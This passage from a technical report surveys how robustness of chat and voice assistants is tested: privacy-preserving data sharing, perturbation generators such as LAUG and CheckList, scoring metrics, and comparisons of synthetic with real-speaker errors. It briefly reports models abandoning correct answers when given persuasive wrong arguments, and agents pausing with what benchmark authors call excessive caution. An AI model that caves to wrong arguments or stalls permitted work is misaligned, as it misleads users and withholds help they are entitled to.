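Redaction can destroy the part of a message that the evaluator wants to test. A standard tool would turn the caller's request from the train-booking example into "I want to go to PLACE, sorry, I mean PLACE". The correction is still there, but no one can tell whether an assistant picked the right city. Replacing the cities with two others, such as Leeds and York, would let evaluators check this again. But it would also remove any misspelling in the original, and evaluators could no longer test whether a speech recogniser confuses the names that callers say.

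If failures are more common in messages with personal details, removing those messages entirely makes the failure rate look too low, just as leaving out a group of users with more failures would. This may well be true of voice systems, since the agents Ray and Barres tested had trouble taking down names, addresses and codes.

Untidy messages are also the hardest to redact. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the rule-based tool first used to clean WildChat often missed personal details, especially badly formatted ones. Sharing the messiest messages therefore carries a higher risk of exposing someone. If a company withholds them, evaluators get a log that is cleaner than what users actually write.

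Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled access, under agreements that forbid researchers from identifying or profiling users. A researcher could then run an assistant on the original text inside a secure system and take out only the results. This preserves everything a robustness test needs, except that outsiders cannot repeat the test without the company's permission.

### Reporting patterns instead of conversations

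A company can also publish summaries. Anthropic's Clio uses AI models to study conversations, so that analysts see patterns rather than the chats themselves. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, then software groups similar summaries and another model describes each group. Groups with too few users do not appear in the results.

Such a report shows evaluators what people use an assistant for and roughly how often, and they can use those frequencies to weight other test data. But they cannot give an assistant a label such as "help with travel plans" and see whether it books the wrong city. The minimum group size also hides behaviour that only a few users show. Clio could report self-corrections only if someone set it to look for them, because a summary of the Liverpool caller's request would probably say only that the caller wanted a train to Cambridge.

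### Synthetic text with differential privacy

A company could instead train a language model on its logs and publish the new conversations that the model writes. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so the published text might contain a real user's words. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding randomness during training. The limit applies to any two logs, L and L′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure G is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

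P[G(L) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[G(L′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. With ε = 8 and δ = 0, an output could be almost 3,000 times as likely, so a guarantee of differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

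The same limit makes rare errors difficult to reproduce. Suppose one caller in the log writes "Kaimbrige", and without her data this spelling would have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the published text. With ε = 1, her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If ten callers wrote it, the limit would be e¹⁰ in a million, or about 2%. The published text may therefore imitate common habits well but omit most rare ones, and a robustness test that uses it would give too favourable a result if the rare ones cause the failures.

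If the guarantee covers only single messages, the arithmetic for ten callers also applies to one caller with ten messages. Someone who mentions her illness in ten messages would then have much weaker protection than the stated ε implies. To prevent this, the guarantee has to cover everything a person wrote, which generally requires more noise or more users.

A failure rate is much easier to protect than text. In a sample of 380 conversations, each from a different user, adding enough random noise to the failure count to achieve ε = 1 changes it by one conversation on average, or about a quarter of a percentage point. For a failure rate near 10%, the sampling error is already about three points, so the added noise barely reduces accuracy.

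### Comparing messages on the user's device

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method that leaves real messages on users' devices. Apple writes many synthetic emails and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers representing features such as topic and length. It sends the embeddings to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device finds which synthetic email is closest to a few of its owner's recent emails, then sends Apple the result with random noise added. Apple learns which synthetic emails devices choose most often overall, and can use those emails to produce training or test data.

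Because of the noise, measuring rare habits takes many more devices. In the simplest such scheme, each device sends a yes-or-no answer to a question, such as whether its owner's message contains a self-correction, and randomly sends the false answer some of the time. With ε = 1, it sends the true answer with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%. If 2% of messages contain a self-correction, measuring that share to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 900,000 devices, compared with about 19,000 if every device sent the true answer. Apple has enough devices, but most developers of assistants do not.

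Devices can also choose only from messages Apple wrote. If none of the synthetic messages contains a change of mind, the results can't show that real ones do. An embedding that mainly reflects topic and length might also place a sentence with a typing error next to its corrected version, and the comparison would then be a poor measure of how often people make typing errors. The method is better suited to finding realistic subjects for test messages than realistic mistakes, unless its designers build the comparison around mistakes.

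### Whether synthetic data avoids the problem

Synthetic test data can still expose users if it is derived from their private conversations. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is lonely because her parents are divorcing. Swapping two letters, inserting "um" or paraphrasing the message would keep its private content, so the altered version needs the same protection as the original. A generator trained on logs also needs safeguards, because its output can reproduce private details from them.

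Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by altering text that people wrote specifically for a dataset. The paid workers behind MultiWOZ were planning imaginary trips, so publishing their requests with added hesitations doesn't reveal any real caller's information. Researchers can also alter text that is already public, as long as it doesn't come from users' chats. The chats in WildChat, for example, are just as personal now that they are public.

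Privacy is a better reason than cost for outsiders to test on substitutes, but a weaker one for a company with its own logs. Such a company can often grade a few hundred real conversations in-house and publish the failure rate without revealing what anyone wrote. Outsiders have to use text such as MultiWOZ, which is safe to share but unrealistic because no real traveller wrote it. A program then has to add whatever real travellers would have contributed, from misspelled stations to changes of mind.

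## How perturbations are made and scored

Evaluators usually start with a test request and its recorded correct answer, called a *label*. A program then changes the request to imitate real variation, for example by misspelling a word or adding a hesitation. This automatic change is called a *perturbation*. The evaluator checks whether the assistant still answers correctly, but the test is valid only if the evaluator knows how the perturbation affects the label.

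### Four changes to one request

Liu and colleagues explain LAUG with the request "I want to go to Cambridge", whose label gives Cambridge as the destination. LAUG can change the request in four ways.

The simplest method edits single words. The program replaces a word with a synonym ("I wishing to go to Cambridge"), inserts a word ("I need want to go to Cambridge"), swaps two words ("I to want go to Cambridge") or deletes one. It always leaves "Cambridge" unchanged, so the label stays the same. A separate edit, slot-value replacement, changes Cambridge to Liverpool and updates the label to match. The new names do not appear in the training data, so this edit tests whether the model can recognise a destination from the rest of the sentence.

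The paraphrasing method gives a label to a language model, SC-GPT, which writes a new sentence to express it. Given a label for a train to Cambridge that arrives by 20:45, it produced "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45." The sentence leaves out the word "train", as people often do once they have mentioned it. To get such omissions in the right places, Liu and colleagues add an asterisk to the label when the user first raises a topic, and SC-GPT then writes a fuller sentence. The new sentence should still match the label, but SC-GPT sometimes alters a name or a time, so the program looks for near matches to the original details and replaces them with the originals. It discards sentences that leave out or add information.

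The third method imitates errors in speech recognition. One program reads the request aloud in a synthetic voice, and another, DeepSpeech2, turns the sound back into text. "Leicester" may come back as "lester", and "for 3 people" as "free people". LAUG then searches the new text for something that resembles the original detail and makes that the correct answer, so "lester" replaces "Leicester" in the label. If the name is too garbled to find, LAUG removes it from the label. A model can therefore get full marks for copying "lester", or for recording no destination when the name is unrecognisable. The test measures how well a model reads a bad transcript, which is easier than identifying the destination the traveller intended.

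The last method adds speech disfluencies: pauses filled with "um" or "uh", repeats ("I, I want to go"), restarts, in which the speaker says "I just" and then begins again, and repairs, such as the Liverpool self-correction. The label is still Cambridge in every case. LAUG places the pauses and repeats using a model trained on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The filler words and correction phrases also follow their frequencies in Switchboard. But Liu and colleagues always put the repairs on a detail that the model being tested has to extract, to mislead it. People also correct verbs and pronouns, and those corrections would probably do less harm.

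The table compares the four methods on the MultiWOZ booking conversations. "Details" are items such as destinations and times, and the last column shows how many points BERT lost.

| Method | Effect on the label | Words changed | Details changed | Sentences judged acceptable | Labels judged correct | BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | Same, or changes with the detail | 16.0% | 36.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 2.4 |
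| Paraphrase | Same | 74.4% | 13.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 4.9 |
| Speech recognition | Follows the misheard detail | 14.5% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 11.1 |
| Disfluency | Same | 30.4% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 7.4 |

The amount of changed text poorly predicts how much performance drops. Speech recognition changed the fewest words but lowered BERT's score the most, probably because so many of the changes affected details. Within the disfluency method, pauses lowered scores by about two points, while repeats and restarts made almost no difference.

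### What the quality checks establish

The percentages of acceptable sentences and correct labels come from annotators, who checked 1,000 sentences from each method. They answered yes or no to whether each sentence was reasonable and whether its label was right. Paraphrases and disfluencies had to keep the original meaning, while words changed by speech recognition only had to sound like the original ones.

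The scores of 95% to 99% show that LAUG mostly produces acceptable sentences with correct labels. Nobody asked the annotators how often a traveller would say such things, so the scores don't show whether the sentences are as common in real use as in the test. A test set in which every traveller says "um" twice per sentence could still get a perfect score.

Even a few wrong labels matter when the measured loss is small. Annotators rejected 3% of the labels for word edits, and a correct answer usually counts as an error when the label is wrong. Label errors could therefore explain part of BERT's 2.4-point loss on word edits, but they could hardly explain its 11-point loss on speech recognition.

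### Answers that must stay and answers that must change

Slot-value replacement differs from the other word edits because a correct model has to change its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two kinds of test in CheckList, a method of testing language models adapted from software engineering. An *invariance test* requires the answer to stay the same after the edit, while a *directional expectation test* requires it to change in a known way, or at least not to move in the wrong direction.

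Two perturbations were tested on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect the result, but it changed Google's result in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's service rated 34.6% of such tweets as clearly more positive than before. These results are from 2019, and the services have changed since.

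Neither kind of test needs a labelled dataset, because the evaluator compares a model's two outputs with each other, so a company could run these tests on its own unlabelled logs. But a model can pass an invariance test by making the same mistake twice. A broken assistant that always answers "Cambridge" would pass every invariance test on the Cambridge request and fail only the test that replaces Cambridge with Liverpool.

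CheckList also includes simple test sentences written from scratch. It is good at finding different types of failure. In an experiment, language software developers who used it wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

### Changes across a dialogue

LAUG changes what users say in a turn but never adds a turn. Real conversations also contain greetings, waits and requests to repeat something. Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, inserted such exchanges into dialogues that a model had to summarise. In one, a speaker asks the other to repeat a remark and gets a paraphrase of it. The researchers also cut messages into five-word pieces and joined consecutive messages.

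None of these changes should affect a good summary. Annotators judged that the original summary still fitted 97.5% of 480 perturbed dialogues, some of which had changes inside a single message. The models nevertheless tended to include a remark once someone had repeated it, even if they had left it out before. Gupta and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

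*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) used a more forceful extra turn, giving models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Seven leading models abandoned their correct answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. Few users respond to a correct answer with a well-made argument against it, so these figures measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often they abandon correct answers in practice.

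People can also rewrite whole dialogues by hand. Peng and colleagues used crowdsourcing to collect wordy, terse and misspelled versions of the same conversations. In their printed example of a terse user, every message is short, whereas a program that alters each turn separately can make the user terse in one message and wordy in the next. Someone has to pay for every new handmade version, however.

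### Accents and background noise

LAUG's synthetic speech is clear and has no background noise. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) adds accents and background noise, such as the sound of a café. Its simulated callers ask voice agents to do tasks such as rebooking a flight, and a program checks whether the agent leaves the company's database in exactly the right state. Accents and noise don't change what that state should be, so the label remains correct.

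The study compared twelve systems on 90 tasks, with three attempts at each task under each condition: a French accent, coffee-shop noise, and both together. Seven were pipelines that turn speech into text before a language model reads it, and three were speech-to-speech systems that process sound directly.

| Condition | Pipelines: change in tasks completed | Speech-to-speech: change in tasks completed |
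|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Within 5 points |

Results varied widely around the averages, and the worst pipeline lost 17 points to the accent alone. Much of the pipelines' trouble seems to come from transcribing names and codes. Without added noise or accent, the pipelines that transcribed these more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. In speech-to-speech systems, noise instead worsened timing, so that they interrupted callers or left long silences.

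These results favour speech-to-speech systems, unlike those of *VocalBench-DF* on revised speech. EVA-Bench can also simulate a bad telephone line, but the comparison of twelve systems did not include that condition.

### Incomplete and confusing requests

Rules can swap letters or insert "um", but they can't easily make a request vague or impatient. Researchers now use language models for these harder changes, and sometimes for the simple ones too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for example, uses a language model both to paraphrase requests for agents (assistants that carry out tasks by calling software tools) and to add typing errors to them.

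*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUT-Bench, which is built from 234 tasks, each with a clear version of the user's request. A language model rewrote every request in six flawed ways, making 1,638 test cases including the clear versions. The table gives the success rates of the two best models.

| Version of the request | What the rewriting does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
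|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nothing | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| Goal switching | Adds unrelated side requests | 41.5% | 37.2% |
| Contradictory constraints | Adds conditions that conflict | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Information overload | Adds irrelevant background | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| Impatience and hostility | Adds blame or pressure | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| Fabricated parameters | Adds settings that do not exist | 35.5% | 32.1% |
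| Underspecification | Removes details such as a time or place | 24.8% | 28.6% |

Missing information reduced performance the most for nearly all of the 19 models. Scores on ideal requests are low partly because strict marking requires an agent to take every necessary action in the right order and reach the right final state.

The correct answer is harder to know after these changes than after LAUG's. Suppose a user asks for a train to Cambridge and adds a condition that no Cambridge train meets. RUT-Bench still scores the agent against the outcome of the original task, but a good assistant might stop and ask what the user wants. The same problem affects requests with missing details, because the users' messages appear to be fixed in advance and an agent that asks "Which day?" may never get an answer. Yang and colleagues regard some of these pauses as excessive caution. A language model checked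 that the missing details could still be worked out from the conversation, but if it was wrong in some cases, RUT-Bench penalises agents there for asking sensible questions.

RUT-Bench also gives each kind of request equal weight, so six out of seven test cases are flawed. GPT-5.4 scored 37.3% overall on this mix. Yang and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and it found flaws in only 22.6%. If 22.6% of the test requests were flawed, with the six flaws equally common, GPT-5.4's score would rise to about 42%. If all the flawed requests were underspecified, it would be about 40%. Underspecification was the most common flaw in the sample, so the score on a realistic mix would probably lie between the two, provided that WildChat's users resemble the agent's.

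### Average loss, worst case and flips

GPT-5.4 completed 103 of the 234 ideal tasks and 97 of the tasks with goal switching. These totals would be the same whether the side requests caused six tasks to fail and changed no other outcomes, or caused 30 to fail and 24 others to succeed.

Three scores measure the difference. In the invented results below, an assistant answers five booking requests, first in their original form and then with three perturbations.

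| Request | Original | Typing error | Paraphrase | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |

The *mean drop* is the accuracy on the originals minus the average accuracy on the perturbed versions. The assistant gets 4 of the 5 originals right (80%) and 11 of the 15 perturbed versions (73.3%), so the mean drop is 6.7 points.

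The *worst-case accuracy* is the share of requests that the assistant gets right in every version. Only request 1 qualifies, so the worst-case accuracy is 20%. (Some researchers use "worst case" for the most harmful type of perturbation, which here is self-correction, with an accuracy of 60%.)

The *flip rate* is the share of perturbed versions whose result differs from the original's. Five of the 15 results differ, so the flip rate is 33%. Three went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

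If b is the share of answers that a perturbation breaks and r the share that it repairs, then

mean drop = b − r, and flip rate = b + r.

Here b is 3/15 and r is 2/15. The drop can therefore be small despite a high flip rate, as long as breaks and repairs nearly cancel out.

For a deployment failure rate, the relevant score is the mean over the perturbed versions, weighted by how common each version is, because each user sends only one version of a request. Worst-case accuracy, which counts a request as correct only if the assistant gets every version right, is much more pessimistic and falls as the evaluator tries more versions. If an assistant had an independent 5% chance of failing on each version, it would get all versions right for 86% of requests with three versions each, but for only 36% with twenty. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number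 of versions.

Some researchers also count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, which makes flip rates harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same type of perturbation. Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, partly because more of Qwen's changes were between wrong answers.

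### How a stable average hides flips

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found breaks and repairs that cancel out in this way in recent models. They put a text of meaningless invented words, about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, before questions from four standard benchmarks. The added text did not change which answers were correct. Because a model's answer to a question can vary between tries, they asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times after nonsense, using ten different nonsense texts.

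For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add a score for *instability*, which ignores the direction of each change:

I = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

They also report *worst-tail degradation*, the average loss on the tenth of questions that suffered most.

GPT-4.1's results show why the extra scores are useful. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the nonsense changed its average accuracy by 0.0 points, but its instability was 4.3 points and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. On the science benchmark GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21.5. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without step-by-step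 reasoning, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions still fell by 10 points.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was zero on average, so a developer could not use one model's fragile questions to test another. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

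Users don't begin their requests with pages of nonsense, so we can't infer much from this experiment about how often they encounter such flips. But random web pages and unrelated earlier questions also caused instability, as did just ten tokens of invented words.

Everyday slips can also make some answers wrong and others right. *perturber* (2026) describes a program that makes small edits to the wording of science questions but leaves the answer options unchanged. Edits involving easily confused words barely affected any model's accuracy, but they changed around fifty of each model's answers. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that correct answers became incorrect mostly where the model had given its top two options almost equal probability. Many of the changed answers were therefore probably close decisions that a small edit could shift either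 way.

If an edit breaks 25 answers and repairs 25 others, the failure rate stays the same even though 50 answers have flipped. An evaluator who wants only the overall failure rate can ignore these flips, but a developer searching for defects needs to see the 25 broken answers. Flips also matter to a customer who words the same request differently on two days and gets two different bookings.

### Separating flips from chance

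Some flips would happen without any perturbation. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time, two independent attempts at the identical question give different results with probability

2p(1 − p).

Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question once in its original form and once with a typing error would see a flip between right and wrong 18% of the time, even if the typing error had no effect.

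Repeating each question 20 times reduces chance variation but doesn't remove it. For a question with p = 0.5, two sets of 20 answers differ by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone. An average of absolute differences is therefore always above zero, and the worst tenth of questions includes some that scored badly by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated comparisons in which both sets of answers came from the questions without nonsense. They subtracted the instability and worst-tail loss in these simulations from their results, and the figures above include this correction.

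A simpler check is to send the same prompt twice. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven models on office tasks such as summarising support cases. A model grader compared each pair of replies and, if their content differed, checked whether their quality did too. For identical prompts, both content and quality differed in 5.7% of pairs on average. For prompts with small changes to spelling, spacing, punctuation, tone or wording, the figure was 14.5%. More than a third of the apparent sensitivity therefore occurred without any change to the prompt. For GPT 5.2, the figures were 6.7% and 9.3%, leaving only 2.6 points attributable to the perturbations.

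Voice agents are also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In the clean-audio part of EVA-Bench, GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the accuracy standard at least once in five attempts on 71% of tasks, but its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row was 28%. Comparing a single call with an accent to a single call without one would therefore show very little about the accent's effect.

### Isolating a cause

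Once the evaluator has allowed for chance, a perturbation test can show what caused a failure, which is difficult to learn from a log. Suppose that, in a log, an assistant fails on 20% of turns with a self-correction and on 5% of other turns. The corrections may not be the cause, because callers who change their minds may have more complicated journeys to plan or may be calling from noisier places. In a perturbation test, the evaluator can give the assistant the same request with and without the correction, so the journey and the noise stay the same.

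Comparing the same requests also takes less data. If a perturbation breaks a share b of n answers and repairs a share r, the standard error of the mean drop is

√[(b + r − (b − r)²) / n].

Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of 1,000 original requests and on 13% of the perturbed versions, because the perturbation breaks 4% of the answers and repairs 1%. Accuracy drops by 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the evaluator instead compared 1,000 ordinary requests with 1,000 different ones containing the disfluency, the margin would be 2.8 points, almost as large as the drop. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take about four times as many requests.

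The comparison isolates a cause only if the edit changes only one thing. The Liverpool repair makes the request longer, adds a second city and signals a change of mind, and any of these could confuse a model. A control sentence such as "I want to go to Cambridge, not Liverpool" would help separate them, because it contains both cities but no change of mind. Bogavelli and colleagues had a similar concern about *τ-Voice*, in which callers with different accents also had different personalities, so EVA-Bench lets accent, noise and the caller's manner be varied independently.

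Testing changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect. The pipelines in EVA-Bench lost 10 points with the accent, 10 with the noise and 19 with both, so the two effects roughly added up. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents with 15,456 perturbed cases, concludes that performance under a mixture of perturbations cannot be inferred from the more harmful one alone. An evaluator who expects callers to have an accent, use a noisy line and change their minds has to test that combination directly.

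## Whether perturbed inputs fail as real inputs do

A perturbation test might show that hesitations and self-corrections lower a model's score by seven points. That figure helps to estimate a deployment failure rate only if real speakers' inputs lower the score by about as much. Checking this requires running the same model on perturbed inputs and on inputs that people produced themselves. In a small comparison of this kind for LAUG, inputs from real speakers lowered scores far more than the perturbations did.

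### LAUG's test with real speakers

Liu and colleagues drew 120 labels from the MultiWOZ test set and asked people to express each one aloud in two ways, in their own words. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever noise was in the room. DeepSpeech2, the speech recogniser that LAUG uses, turned the 240 recordings into text, and people then checked the labels. The table gives BERT's scores before and after the researchers added perturbed dialogues to its training data.

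| Test set | Clean training data | Perturbed dialogues added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 93.40 | 93.32 | −0.08 |
| Perturbed, average of four methods | 86.95 | 91.06 | 4.11 |
| Perturbed, simulated speech recognition only | 82.35 | 89.86 | 7.51 |
| Real speakers | 65.22 | 69.12 | 3.90 |

Before the extra training, BERT scored 28.18 points lower with real speakers than on clean text. Its drop on the perturbed sets was less than a quarter as large, at 6.45 points. The results were similar for MILU, an older model, which dropped 27.78 points with real speakers and 7.05 on the perturbed sets.

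The average is a slightly unfair comparison, because only one of LAUG's four methods involves a speech recogniser, while every real recording went through one. Simulated speech recognition on its own lowered BERT's score by 11.05 points, only 39% of the real loss. Since the same recogniser produced both sets of transcripts, the other 17 points of the real loss probably come mostly from the speakers, who had different voices, spoke in different rooms and chose their own words, whereas the simulation used a synthetic voice reading out test sentences.

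Training on dialogues perturbed with LAUG improved performance on real speech, by 3.90 points for BERT and 3.22 for MILU. The models' gains on the perturbed sets were only slightly larger and matched the direction of the change on real speech.

The same developer would have greatly overestimated how well the model worked with real speakers. After the extra training, BERT's perturbed score was only 2.26 points below its clean score, so the problem looked nearly solved, but the gap with real speakers was still 24.20 points. Training had removed about two thirds of the loss on the perturbed sets but only a seventh of the loss with real speakers, so the perturbed test was a worse guide to the model's actual level of performance than before. This is likely to happen whenever a developer trains and tests with the same generator, because the model learns patterns specific to the generator as well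 as those that also occur in real speech.

Liu and colleagues present the results as verification that LAUG reflects real robustness problems. The results support that claim for the direction of a change, but the speakers were expressing labels the researchers had given them and had no conversation to follow. Results might well be worse for customers, just as they were worse for the public than for recruits on Pittsburgh's bus line. But DeepSpeech2 was a weak recogniser by current standards, and a better one would probably narrow the gap.

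The test also has only 240 utterances, which would give a margin of error of about six points either way if the score behaved like a simple percentage of correct utterances. The 28-point loss is far outside that margin, but the 3.90-point gain is within it. The margin for the gain is really smaller than six points, because both versions of BERT were run on the same recordings. BERT also ranked above MILU with real speakers, but by only 1.67 points, and it was already ahead on the clean test.

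### When perturbations do too much damage

Perturbations can also exaggerate the harm. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, tested four models that answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. They took 1,190 questions and added errors from typing, speech recognition and machine translation, making a synthetic version and a human version of each:

- **Typing.** A program replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. For the human version, three people retyped the questions without being able to see what they were typing.
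- **Speech.** A synthetic voice read the questions to Google's speech recogniser. Three people did the same.
- **Translation.** A program translated the questions into German and back into English. For the human version, Google Translate put professional translators' German versions into English.

The table shows the drop in F1 score for each version, averaged over the four models. F1 measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, out of 100.

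| Source of errors | Loss with synthetic errors | Loss with human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Translation from German | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The synthetic typing errors did more than four times as much damage as the human ones, while the synthetic voice did less than half as much damage as human speakers, so no single correction factor could fix both. A developer who relied on the synthetic versions would have wrongly prioritized typing, because it looked like the most harmful source of errors when it was the least harmful.

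The synthetic errors were more useful for ranking models. On clean questions, BERT scored 84.7 and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of it, scored 84.4. RoBERTa was ahead with every kind of synthetic error and every kind of human error, by as much as 6.5 points for human speech. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic errors could be used to choose between models when natural data is hard to collect. The evidence for this is thin, though, because BERT and RoBERTa were the only close pair. The other two models were at least nine points behind on clean questions.

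The human errors in NoiseQA also differ from those users would make. Users can normally see the screen and correct their mistakes, but the three typists could not, which makes the human version too harsh. It is too mild in another respect, because the typists had the correct spelling in front of them and so never misspelled a name because they didn't know how to write it.

### Why the losses differ

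In NoiseQA, the typing program corrupted about 25% of words, while human typists made errors in only about 9%. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava et al., 2021) found that performance falls roughly in proportion to the share of words with errors. If that holds here, reducing the program's error rate to 9% would lower the loss from 11.1 points to about 4, fairly close to the 2.4-point loss from human errors. Most of the exaggeration would then come from the error rate, which the researchers chose. Ravichander and colleagues point out that an evaluator can set this rate to match expected use or set it higher as a stress test.

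The results for speech are harder to adjust. Google's recogniser got 17% of words wrong with the synthetic voice and 31% with human speakers. Scaling up the loss from the synthetic voice to match the human error rate gives about 10 points, but the actual loss was 13.9. When four people with different accents read the same 100 questions, every model's score varied considerably with the speaker. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic voices do not realistically reproduce human variation.

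The effect of typing errors depends on which words contain them. BERT lost 11.7 points when a program put a typing error in every noun and adjective of a question, but 6.7 when it put one in every conjunction, pronoun and article. A generator that spreads errors differently from real typists will therefore get the loss wrong even if it makes the right number of them. LAUG's self-corrections always affect an important detail, so they are probably too harmful. Most of its word edits avoid such details, so they are probably too mild.

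A real caller may phrase a request oddly, hesitate in the middle and be misheard, all in the same sentence. LAUG applies each of its methods separately, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason real speakers were so much harder. The size of the losses fits their explanation. The four methods lowered BERT's score by 2.4, 4.9, 11.1 and 7.4 points, which add up to 25.8, close to the 28.2 points it lost with real speakers. For MILU, the four losses add up to 28.2 points, and it lost 27.8 with real speakers.

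The match may be a coincidence, however. It would be expected if nearly every real utterance contained all four problems and their effects added up. But when Liu and colleagues examined BERT's errors by hand, they found more than one problem in only a quarter of them. Perturbing the same sentences with all four methods at once would have tested the explanation better, with little extra work.

A generator can only produce the kinds of variation its designers thought of. In the same examination of BERT's errors, unfamiliar wording contributed to 44% of them, more than the characteristics of speech (29%) or noise (25%). LAUG includes a paraphrasing method, but training on perturbed data reduced the errors involving wording only from 21 to 20. The paraphraser had learned from MultiWOZ sentences, so its paraphrases probably resembled them. For example, when one speaker asked "How much should I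 pay for the train ticket?", BERT extracted nothing from the question before or after the extra training.

These counts are rough. The percentages imply 48 errors, which seems too few for a score of 65 on 240 utterances, so the counts may cover only part of the set. A further 29% of the errors were unrelated to robustness and had causes such as the model's generally poor performance. Those errors should count toward a deployment failure rate, but perturbations would not be expected to produce them.

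Speech recognisers usually omit punctuation, and NoiseQA found that removing it from otherwise perfect questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript of human speech raised the score by 6.5 points, more than a third of what BERT had lost. Someone listing speech problems would think of accents and "um" well before a missing question mark, but the synthetic questions included this problem because they went through a real recogniser. Where part of the real process is available, running it is safer than imitating its known effects.

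### Making the errors more realistic

One way to improve a generator is to take its error rates from people's actual mistakes. Náplava and colleagues built KaziText, which uses texts with every error marked and corrected to estimate how often writers misspell words, leave out accents, use the wrong capitals, misplace punctuation and so on. It then inserts errors into clean text at those rates. Users can also choose a group of writers to imitate.

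Error rates vary widely between groups of writers. Students writing in their native English made errors in 4.7% of words, and learners of English in 6.6% to 11.7%, depending on the collection. In Czech, the rate was 5.8% for native students, 15.6% for people in web discussions and 22.1% for learners. If a model's performance falls in proportion to the number of errors, it would fall nearly four times as much with Czech learners as with native students. An evaluator who doesn't know which group uses the assistant can't choose the right rate. Most of these collections also consist of essays, which people write more carefully than messages to a chatbot.

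Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of error matters far more than the mix of types. This helps evaluators, because an overall error rate is much easier to estimate than a detailed profile. But there are exceptions, which an evaluator would miss by counting errors without looking at what they were. When a whole text was put into lower case, a program that finds the names of people and places scored more than 30 points lower in English and Czech, but only nine points lower in German, where all nouns are capitalized and a capital is therefore a weaker clue to a name.

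Another approach is to imitate how people type. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) created MulTypo, which generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout. It replaces a letter only with one next to it in the same row, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It alters long words more often, never changes the first letter, and makes errors more likely towards the end of a word.

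People judged whether sentences with typos looked natural. Some of the typos came from MulTypo and others from a naive program that ignored the keyboard. Each of the twelve languages had 15 sentences of each kind and at least 15 judges. In English, judges accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it did slightly worse (6.0 against 6.6), though that difference could be due to chance. Even in English, judges found a third of MulTypo's sentences unnatural, partly because some had typos in as many as 70% of their words. For some languages, including Georgian and Armenian, more than half of the judges were not native or near-native speakers.

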